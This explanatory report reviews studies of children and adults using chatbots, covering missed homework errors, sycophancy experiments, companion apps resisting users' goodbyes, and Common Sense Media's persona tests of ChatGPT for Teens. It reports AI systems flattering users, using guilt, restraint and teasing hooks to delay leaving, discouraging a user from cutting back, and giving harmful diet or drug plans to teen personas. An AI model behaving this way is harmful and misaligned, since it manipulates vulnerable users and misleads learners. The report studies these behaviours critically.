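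Ruth knows how to expand brackets. She expects +6, sees −6 and stops reading. Daniel missed that lesson, but he can add, subtract and divide, so he checks the arithmetic. The last three lines each follow correctly from the line before, and each one he checks makes him surer of the whole solution. He loses a mark if he copies it, but he may lose more if he studies it carefully, because he will learn that −2(*x* − 3) becomes −2*x* − 6. Faced with 7 − 3(*x* − 2) = 4 in the exam, he'll make the same mistake and answer −1 instead of 3.

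Daniel could still have caught the error by putting −1 back into the original equation. The left side should be 1, but it comes to 13, or to −3 if he gets the sign wrong again. He doesn't need to know how to expand brackets for this, only that a solution has to make the equation true. Many problems can't be checked this way. If a chatbot claims that there are 720 ways to choose three pupils from a class of ten, it has counted the same three pupils in every possible order. The right number is 120, but Daniel has no equation in which to test 720. He also can't check a date or the name of a bridge-builder without looking it up somewhere else.

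A pupil with a mistaken idea may be worse off than one with no idea. If Daniel already believed that −2 times −3 was −6, he could solve the equation himself, get −1 and take the match as proof. Something similar happened in *VArsity* (2025), in which instructors asked a class of 30 university engineering students to find three errors in a ChatGPT solution. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. One had first solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to proceed.

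Sycophancy makes the problem of wrong answers worse, because an agreeable chatbot can confirm the user's mistake. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 adult students used two chatbots, one more agreeable than the other, to find faults in machine-learning programs. With the more agreeable one, they followed bad advice more often and corrected fewer of their own misconceptions. They rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

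*AI just keeps guessing* also cites evidence that prior knowledge strongly affects how well children aged 8 to 13 assess AI answers. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that a lack of knowledge limited university students too. They struggled most with replies that contained no false statement but missed the main point of the question. A lack of knowledge can also make a right answer hard to use. Of the 20 physics students whose chatbots all solved the problem correctly, 12 had not reached a consistent result on their own, and they had trouble following the mathematics. Pupils mostly ask for help with what they don't understand, so they tend to use chatbots where they are least able to check the answers.

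### Doubtful wording and warnings

In one study, adults missed most of a chatbot's errors even though they had ways to check its answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 college students and adult learners, none of them schoolchildren, who were learning introductory statistics online with a chatbot programmed to make particular factual errors. The participants had a textbook, a search engine and a button under each reply for reporting problems, and they were offered a small cash bonus for using the button.

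Participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is little help to beginners. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors, and those who knew less statistics lost more marks.

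The children in Hatfield caught 72% of the robot's errors, but that doesn't show that seven-year-olds are better than adults at spotting them. The children had to judge every answer, while the adults were trying to learn statistics and could choose whether to check. Homework is much more like the adults' task, so the adults' rate of 15% is probably a better guide to how many errors children would catch there, though they might do better or worse.

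In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot wrote. When it expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. When its replies were shorter, learners caught more errors of logic but didn't consult other sources more often. Ozturk and colleagues cite the result in a discussion of children's trust, but Li's (2025) dissertation on the same line of research, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, describes the learners as adults.

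A chatbot that always sounds unsure can make people trust it less, but its tone can't help them tell which answers to doubt. This may explain the mixed effects on learning, because some learners stopped using the chatbot, including when it was right. Steyvers and colleagues got a more useful result with adults by matching the wording of each answer to the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be correct.

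Many products instead carry a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested such a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, aged 12 and 13. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with Maddox, a cartoon fox that gave hints. Some saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The rest were told only to read his messages carefully.

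Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. They made about as many errors as the others and took about as long. Maddox's hints were all correct because people had written them in advance, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch a mistake. Asking for another hint is also not much of a check, since that hint comes from Maddox too. The pupils may have asked for more hints because they were thinking harder, or just because they felt less sure of themselves.

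### When errors become rare

All the experiments that gave children wrong answers did so often. GPT Base was wrong about half the time, the robot's answers were wrong or partly wrong half the time, and three of the five answers shown to the girls in the workshop were wrong. Current chatbots make mistakes on schoolwork much less often. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a commentary on a recent tutoring study, reports errors in 0.14% of messages, or about one in 700.

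Rare errors may be harder to catch because checking so seldom finds one. Suppose a pupil takes two minutes to check a reply. If half of the replies are wrong, she finds an error every four minutes on average. If one in 700 is wrong, finding an error takes her more than 23 hours. Most people would stop checking long before that, and it would be hard to call them careless.

The errors that remain may also be less obvious. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested three models on 21 physics questions and found high accuracy on most of them. On one question, about adding velocities, GPT-5.2 gave the same kind of confident wrong answer every time, so a pupil who asked again would have received another wrong answer. Some of the right answers came with faulty reasoning, so a pupil could check the result against the answer key and still learn incorrect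 physics from the explanation.

Even so, errors that are harder to catch can do less damage in total if there are fewer of them. In 100 answers of which half are wrong, a pupil who catches 72% of the errors misses 14. If only two are wrong, she misses at most two. She is much better off with the more accurate chatbot, unless its reliability leads her to use it for far more questions or for ones where a mistake matters more.

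Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, came closest to testing how the frequency of errors matters. They gave 252 learners twelve maths problems, with either no feedback or feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved more than those who got none, but those whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no clear gain over that group. The always-wrong group also spent longer and were more confused, and the researchers suggest that they learned by noticing the errors and puzzling over them. The final test repeated the questions from the first one, so the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

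The pattern of constant errors doing less harm than occasional ones would be worrying if it extended to rare errors, but Steinbach and colleagues tested no error rates between zero and 50%. Researchers could test this directly by hiding the same wrong answer in three sets of replies, with many, few or no other errors, and comparing how many pupils notice it. This would take a lot of pupils' time, since each would have to work through perhaps fifty replies to encounter one mistake. The task would also have to look like ordinary homework, because pupils who know they are looking for errors behave differently.

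### After the lesson

Bastani and colleagues held their exam straight after practice, and Contractor and Reyes waited a week, so neither measured lasting effects. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of an AI maths tutor in British classrooms, where human tutors supervised the AI and approved the vast majority of its messages without changes. This trial didn't measure lasting effects either, and the researchers write that doing so would mean following pupils for months and using outside exams. ChatGPT has existed only since 2022, and nobody has yet followed pupils from their first chatbot homework to the end of school.

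A false belief could fade over that time or become the basis for others. One in mathematics has a fair chance of being corrected, because Daniel's teacher will teach brackets again and mark his mistakes. A wrong idea about medicine, a classmate or something in the news may never come up in an exam. The experiments test schoolwork with known answers, so they can't show how long such ideas last or how young people act on them. Even at school, a mistake is corrected only if someone notices it, and a teacher who has never looked into the history of the iron bridge may well give the paragraph about Thomas Harlow full marks.

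## Experiments on friendly chatbots and on leaving a conversation

The chatbot's praise may have made the girl more willing to believe in Thomas Harlow, and its offer of a ghost story kept her at the screen. Researchers have tested both effects by varying a chatbot's manner and by measuring what people do when it tries to delay their leaving. Nearly all the participants were adults. In the main experiment with young people, the minors read conversations instead of having them.

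### A warm reply and a plain one

For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15, through an online research panel. The children were 13 on average, and 94% had used a general-purpose assistant, while 58% had used a companion chatbot. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they put their plan on record in advance.

Everyone read two short conversations in which a pupil tells a chatbot that the rest of their project group ignored their ideas. GPT-4.5 wrote both, at 175 and 179 words. In the "relational" version, the chatbot talks like a friend. It replies "Oh no, that must've really hurt!", adds "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you", and ends with "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the "transparent" version, it is polite but cooler. It says that AI "doesn't experience feelings", mentions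 that many students feel left out in such situations, and refers to research on teamwork. Both conversations end with the pupil planning to speak to the group the next day.

The order of the two conversations was random. After each one, the adolescents rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5, and at the end they chose the one they would rather use and gave a reason. Their parents did the same, and both groups answered questions about the adolescent's mood and relationships.

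| Adolescents' average rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The differences were statistically significant for everything except helpfulness. Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, so a chatbot for young people could be open about its limits without seeming less useful. However, the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), and it missed significance only in a statistical model that could also adjust for age, gender and parents' education. Given the spread of the ratings, it would have been significant in a simple comparison of each adolescent's two scores.

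The result for trust is also less certain than the others. When the researchers adjusted for further factors, such as how often the adolescents used ChatGPT, they reported that the effects on likeability, human-likeness and closeness remained, but did not list trust among them. The effect on closeness was by far the clearest.

Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% liked both. Another 27, about one in ten of the whole sample, wanted to chat with neither. Parents were more cautious, with 53% choosing the relational style and 29% the transparent one.

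The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their average anxiety score was 51.3, compared with 44.9, on a scale where the average for young people is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Their friendships were weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots. Depressive symptoms did not differ clearly.

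Kim and colleagues see a possible risk of emotional reliance, which means turning to a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it displaces other people or is hard to give up. But the experiment did not measure reliance. Two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the relational style, and their anxiety was close to average. The about 35 who preferred the transparent chatbot were the unusual group, with anxiety well below average. A parent has little reason to treat a preference for the relational style as a warning sign, since most young people share it.

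The two conversations differed in tone as well as in honesty about being a machine. The transparent chatbot sounded stiff, and the experiment included no warm version that said it had no feelings. Some adolescents may therefore have disliked the stiffness rather than the honesty. Above all, the adolescents gave first impressions of someone else's written conversation, which can't show whether they would come back to such a chatbot every evening, confide in it or see less of their friends.

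### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

A chatbot can also win trust by agreeing with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models did this. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the community had decided that the poster had, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

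The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and the rest to a version instructed to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

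Participants also liked the flattering chatbot better. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that its average ratings were 8% higher for competence and reliability and 9% higher for moral character. Participants' average rating of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions was 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale.

Some of that difference may come from the other chatbot's harshness. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is not balanced advice, so people may have been avoiding a scolding as much as seeking praise. The experiment also recorded people's intentions immediately after one conversation and did not check whether they came back.

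In another experiment, 804 adults read replies to an imagined dispute, some in a neutral style and some in the style of a close friend. The friendly style did not change how right they felt, but it raised their moral trust in replies that disagreed with them, though not in replies that agreed. This fits the suggestion by Ibrahim and colleagues that chatbots should learn kind but honest disagreement, since people may take criticism better from a friendly source. In a further experiment, flattering replies shifted people's judgements of the dispute by about as much whether they were told a human or an AI had written them. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine, like the one in Kim and colleagues' transparent version, may therefore do little against flattery.

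### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, although they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, while the program can still reply.

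To see how companion apps use the moment when a user says goodbye, the researchers tested six popular ones. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app, for a total of 1,200 farewells. Two people sorted the replies, which included six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
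|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraining the user in words | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
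| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz used at least one in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%, followed by Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellbeing app, used none. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and sold no paid extras at the time. A companion chatbot can evidently let users leave without these tactics, but one app isn't enough evidence to tell whether its business model is the reason.

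Press reports give both 37% and 43% as the share of replies to goodbyes that were manipulative. The 37% is the average for the five apps that used the tactics (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish, the sixth app, which didn't use them, lowers the share to 31% of 1,200. The paper's abstract gives 43% for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the counts for the individual apps don't support that figure. Excluding both Flourish and Chai would produce 43%, although the paper doesn't describe such a calculation. The best single figure is 37%, provided it is reported as applying to five of the six apps.

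The abstract also calls these "real farewells", but a language model wrote the user's side. Each conversation was new and short, so the rates may differ for people who have used an app for months. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of the clinginess may be part of a character's written personality, though teenagers who use these apps meet the same characters.

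### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics work. In a preregistered experiment, 1,161 adults with an average age of 42 talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them in a message to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics. The researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. People could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

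In a separate experiment, 1,137 other adults each read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how much they would want to stop using the app. The last column of the table is based on their ratings. The neutral goodbye in this experiment was worded slightly differently.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages the user sent afterwards | Seconds the user stayed | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
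|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I need you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The largest effect came from hinting that the user would miss something, after which people sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The researchers describe this as an increase of up to 14-fold (the total is nearly 16 times as high). The multiple is large because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral goodbye. The hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

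The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, probably because annoyed people send a quick retort and leave. Guilt explained none of the effects, which is unsurprising because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

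A follow-up experiment with 1,160 adults gives firmer evidence on enjoyment because it compared people who received the hint with people who didn't. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people in both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, at about 57. The hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, suggested talking again after 8 p.m. Much of the extra engagement was therefore people trying to leave a second time, which a company that counted only messages would record as success.

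Restraint and "I need you" messages greatly increased users' wish to quit the app, and pressing for an answer increased it somewhat. Hinting at something to miss kept people longest and was one of two tactics that did not increase the wish to quit, although people rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Complaints from users may therefore lead companies to drop the clingy messages, but probably not the hints.

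An important difference between the experiment and real use is that the researchers told people to say goodbye. The hint also practically invites an answer, while the neutral reply closes the conversation, so a harmless question at the same point might also have kept people talking. All participants in these experiments were adults, and De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a group that future research should cover.

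### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Staying a minute and a half after a goodbye matters little by itself. The larger worry is that months of such conversations could leave people lonelier or unable to stop. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

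The researchers randomly divided the participants into nine groups. A third typed, a third talked to a neutral voice, and a third talked to a livelier, more emotional one. Within each third, some chose their own subjects, some received a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some received an impersonal one (such as how history shaped technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (feeling a need for it or distress without it), and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful results).

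In the revised summary of the trial, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. Random assignment makes this comparison between groups trustworthy. The groups did differ in how long they talked, averaging 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the lively one. Speaking may take longer than typing, which could explain the difference between text and voice but not the difference between the two voices.

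The original version, from March 2025, instead reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and that this advantage faded with heavy use. Those results came from comparing people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was a much keener user, relative to the rest of her group, than someone who talked to the lively voice for ten minutes. Matching people on time therefore partly undoes the random assignment, so the revised summary is safer to rely on.

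In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the month, depended on it more, had more problematic use and spent less time with other people. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned them to heavy use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but a man whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Heavy use may be a cause of loneliness, a result of it, or both.

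The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely. Other trials have included such a group, and their results conflict. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes the largest of these. Researchers assigned half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the other half went about their normal lives. The chatbot users found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone and saw less of their friends and families. The article doesn't give the size of these changes, and in a trial that large even a tiny change can be statistically significant.

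Three smaller trials found no harm on average. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Loneliness did not differ between the groups, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Texting another student reduced loneliness, but a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a wellbeing chatbot became slightly less lonely over a semester than those who did not.

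The design of the chatbot may explain part of the conflict. The wellbeing app encouraged students to do things with other people, such as thanking someone, whereas the French participants had conversations about themselves that may have replaced time with others. The results also depend on what people would otherwise have done, because an evening with a chatbot is probably worse compared with dinner with a friend than compared with a word game.

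### From adults to teenagers

No randomised trial from 2026 seems to have given minors a friendly or flattering chatbot for several weeks and measured loneliness or dependence. The participants closest in age are the first-semester students in the UBC trial. Ethics may be one reason, since a review board that lets adults talk to a chatbot that discourages them from leaving would probably hesitate to allow the same for a lonely 13-year-old.

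There are good reasons to expect larger effects in teenagers. In the Star-Telegram, Ha, a researcher at Arizona State University, describes adolescence as a crucial time for learning to handle conflict, see another person's point of view and set boundaries. Young people learn these skills largely through emotional encounters with friends, partners and family. EducationHQ reports that Ha and colleagues worry about "relational displacement", in which conversations with AI replace those encounters. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot could miss some of the practice with people that most adults have had for years, and a four-week trial would be too short to show the effect.

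Previous use of companion chatbots may also matter. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used them before became more dependent on ChatGPT. Fewer than 30% of the adults in that trial had used one, compared with 58% of the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This comparison is rough because the two studies recruited people differently, and earlier use may be a sign of an existing need for company rather than its cause.

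Other evidence suggests that the effects on minors could be similar to those on adults, or smaller. Among the adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, older people tended to become more dependent than younger ones, contrary to the usual worry about youth. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed how much flattery raised trust and the wish to return. Neither result necessarily applies to people under 18. Some teenagers may also recognise a teasing goodbye as a trick because they have seen many like it in games and social media. Parents, bedtimes and school also end many of their conversations, whatever the chatbot replies.

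Kim and colleagues could have provided the most direct comparison between adolescents and parents, because both read the same two conversations. Adolescents preferred the relational chatbot more often than parents did, but the researchers were interested in which chatbot parents wanted for their child, so the difference may reflect parental caution. Parents also rated both chatbots for trust and closeness, but the analysis left out those ratings, which could show whether the friendly style wins more trust from adolescents than from their parents.

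The effect of a teasing goodbye is probably the adult finding that best carries over to teenagers. It needs only curiosity and a few minutes of conversation, and teenagers have plenty of curiosity, though they might stay for a shorter or longer time than adults. Flattery probably affects teenagers in the same direction as adults. Their reaction to "I need you", which adults disliked, is harder to predict. A young teenager might find it funny, or might take it as affection and feel guilty about leaving. There is no settled adult result on loneliness to apply to teenagers.

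The adult trials are least informative about the heaviest young users. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over 28 days, a little less than the average child who used Character.AI in Ofcom's tracking data. The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, less than a third of the time the 13-year-old girl in Ofcom's data spent on PolyBuzz in one day.

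## Tests of real products with accounts posing as minors

Researchers can also study how chatbots treat teenagers without recruiting any. In a persona test, an adult opens an account with a stated age of, say, 13, writes messages a teenager of that age might send, and records the replies. This puts no child at risk and tests the product teenagers use, with the company's own instructions and filters in place.

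### What a persona test can show

A persona test can show that a behaviour occurs, and one reply is enough to disprove a claim that a product never behaves that way. Fortune (2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against drug use or extreme dieting, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it anyway.

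Such a test can't show how often real teenagers get replies like that, because that also depends on how often they send such messages. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot gives bad answers to half of all messages about crash diets. If crash diets come up in one of every 1,000 conversations with teenagers, about one conversation in 2,000 includes a bad answer, but if they come up in one of every 50, about one in 100 does. A persona test doesn't measure how common the subject is, and testers usually choose messages that they expect to cause trouble. Only the company has the records that would show how often teenagers raise the subject.

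A test that finds no problem also doesn't rule one out. If a behaviour never appears in 300 independent attempts, its true rate could still be about 1%. A tester's new account lacks the months of saved conversations that can shape a chatbot's replies to a teenager.

Comparisons are more reliable than single rates. If testers send the same messages before and after a company changes its product, their choice of messages affects both sets of replies, so the difference between the two rates is informative even if neither matches ordinary use. Common Sense Media used this method in 2026 to test the teenage version of ChatGPT.

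### What OpenAI promised for teenagers

OpenAI announced that version on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT switches it on automatically for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The company promised reminders to take breaks and cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI. It also said that ChatGPT should not use romantic language, foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. New study tools would steer pupils who wanted a finished assignment towards step-by-step help. Parents who linked their account to their child's could set schedules and receive alerts about some serious risks.

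Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the report of the test, describes the teenage version as a collection of settings, instructions, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort messages or users into categories) rather than a separate model.

The rules for its behaviour are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should act. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users under 18, with four commitments: putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, promoting support from people offline, treating teenagers as teenagers, and setting clear expectations. Under the more specific version that accompanied the August launch, the model should take extra care not to "initiate relational framing", for example by calling itself the user's friend, and should not suggest that it has personal feelings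 for the user, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. OpenAI presents these rules as intended behaviour, so a persona test can check how closely the product follows them.

OpenAI's promise about breaks was less firm than it sounded, because its help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, lists reminders that "may encourage breaks". The reminders also predated August. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) had announced more frequent ones for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT, without stating how long.

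### Four thousand prompts

Common Sense Media began testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts before the launch. Its testers sent prompts from 13 July to 17 August, then repeated them from 25 August to 28 September on accounts that had the new mode. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each period. Most of the accounts gave ages from 13 to 17, and a few gave 19 to test whether ChatGPT would detect that the user was younger. The testers generally kept the default settings.

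One set of prompts had 390 different messages about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a referral to some kind of help. Another set had 168 messages on matters such as friendships and crushes, which testers sent from both a 13-year-old's and a 17-year-old's account. To test homework help, they used each of two accounts to ask 40 times for a completed mathematics or history assignment.

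Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five levels, and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall, one level better. The group made its tests more demanding between the two ratings, so the worse rating doesn't show that safety declined. The new rating is based on how severe and how likely each harm is, not on an average, so a serious failure in one area can decide it. This makes the separate results more useful than the overall rating.

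### Break reminders and friendly replies

The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, though that total means little by itself because a short chat doesn't need a reminder. Both reminders appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. One came about 40% of the way through and the other at about 60%. No reminder appeared in three-hour sessions that the testers split among several chats. Common Sense Media concludes that ChatGPT seems to track the length of each chat instead of the time a teenager spends in the app.

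If so, a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could spend a whole evening on ChatGPT without seeing a reminder. In Ofcom's tracking data, the average child who used ChatGPT spent less than a minute and a half on it per visit. Such a child will never see a reminder and hardly needs one. The design is more likely to fail a heavy user who makes many short visits, like the girl who opened PolyBuzz 32 times in a day. Some laws now require break reminders, but these reminders can't do much for her if each new chat restarts the timer.

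ChatGPT also remained friendly after the launch. Most of its replies to the 168 messages were practically the same as before, and some matched almost word for word. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me," a sentence it had also written in the earlier round. When a tester asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed but mentioned that sleep is important. It told a user who confessed to a crush that it could not return those feelings, then offered to "keep chatting in a friendly way".

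Some of these replies are easier to defend than others because the Model Spec tells the model not to *initiate* relational framing, and here the testers initiated it. The rule against implying feelings has no such exception, yet ChatGPT gave its favourite colour as "Probably deep blue" and called curiosity its "closest equivalent to a hobby". Naming a favourite colour may be harmless, and refusing to name one would be tiresome. The reply about not stopping is a more serious failure because the user had suggested that she might be overusing the product, and the reply gave her a reason to ignore that possibility. It was still milder than a companion chatbot's reply to the same complaint in an earlier Common Sense Media test.

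ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the worry was the user's attachment to ChatGPT itself. The model can evidently give the right kind of advice, so OpenAI needs to make it do so when the worry is about ChatGPT.

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the test, told NPR that humanlike language in AI is "not OK for kids", and probably not for adults (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). In the experiments, adolescents felt closer to a chatbot that talked like a friend, which supports part of his concern, but nobody has shown how months of such replies affect teenagers.

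### A question can be a hook or a safety check

The largest change after the launch was in how often ChatGPT asked questions. The table compares how it replied to the 201 messages that called for a referral.

| Replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |
| Ended with a question | 28% | 2% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
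| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a hotline, a professional or other medical help | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The disappearance of the questions is a loss for a teenager in danger, even if it looks like progress to anyone concerned only with engagement. Before the launch, ChatGPT asked users who described worrying physical symptoms whether they felt faint at that moment or had trouble breathing. Doctors ask such questions to learn whether a patient needs an ambulance or an appointment. Common Sense Media gives several examples from after the launch in which ChatGPT asked nothing, even though the user or a friend might have been in immediate danger.

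Many of ChatGPT's new replies still invited the user to keep talking without finding out how the user was. After a tester described experiences that suggested psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, ChatGPT ended its reply with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." Other replies ended with offers to help the user work out what healthy eating looks like or what support a school provides.

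A question is a safety check rather than a hook if the answer would change the advice. A chatbot should respond differently to a frightened user who is alone than to one whose mother is in the next room. When the girl with the bridge accepts a ghost story, her answer doesn't change the help she needs with her homework. By this standard, not all the questions ChatGPT stopped asking were hooks. Nearly all of the earlier replies contained a question, but only 28% ended with one, so most of the questions came in the middle of replies, where they did less to prompt another message. A rule that only required fewer questions could remove safety checks as well as hooks.

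A question alone doesn't protect teenagers, because they can ignore it and carry on. Common Sense Media has seen other assistants refuse to continue until the user answers. This makes the question more effective, but it could also drive away a teenager who finds it intrusive.

The headline finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals mostly reflects a failure that predated the launch. The share of replies without any referral was 23% before the launch and 26% after it, a difference of about six replies out of 201. The share that gave a hotline number fell more, particularly for messages about depression, where it dropped from 63% to 3%. For substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the clinicians judged that none of those replies needed them. A teenager who sees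 a hotline number in every ordinary answer may stop noticing it.

Companies turn users' reactions into training data, and ChatGPT twice interrupted a conversation to ask for a reaction. An hour into a discussion of disordered eating, it asked for a rating in the app store. In another conversation, in which the persona seemed to be losing touch with reality, it displayed two replies and asked which the user preferred. A person in that state may well prefer the reply that agrees with her. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that preference would have reached a reward model, but OpenAI uses teenagers' conversations to improve its models by default, according to its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

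### Shorter replies in harder words

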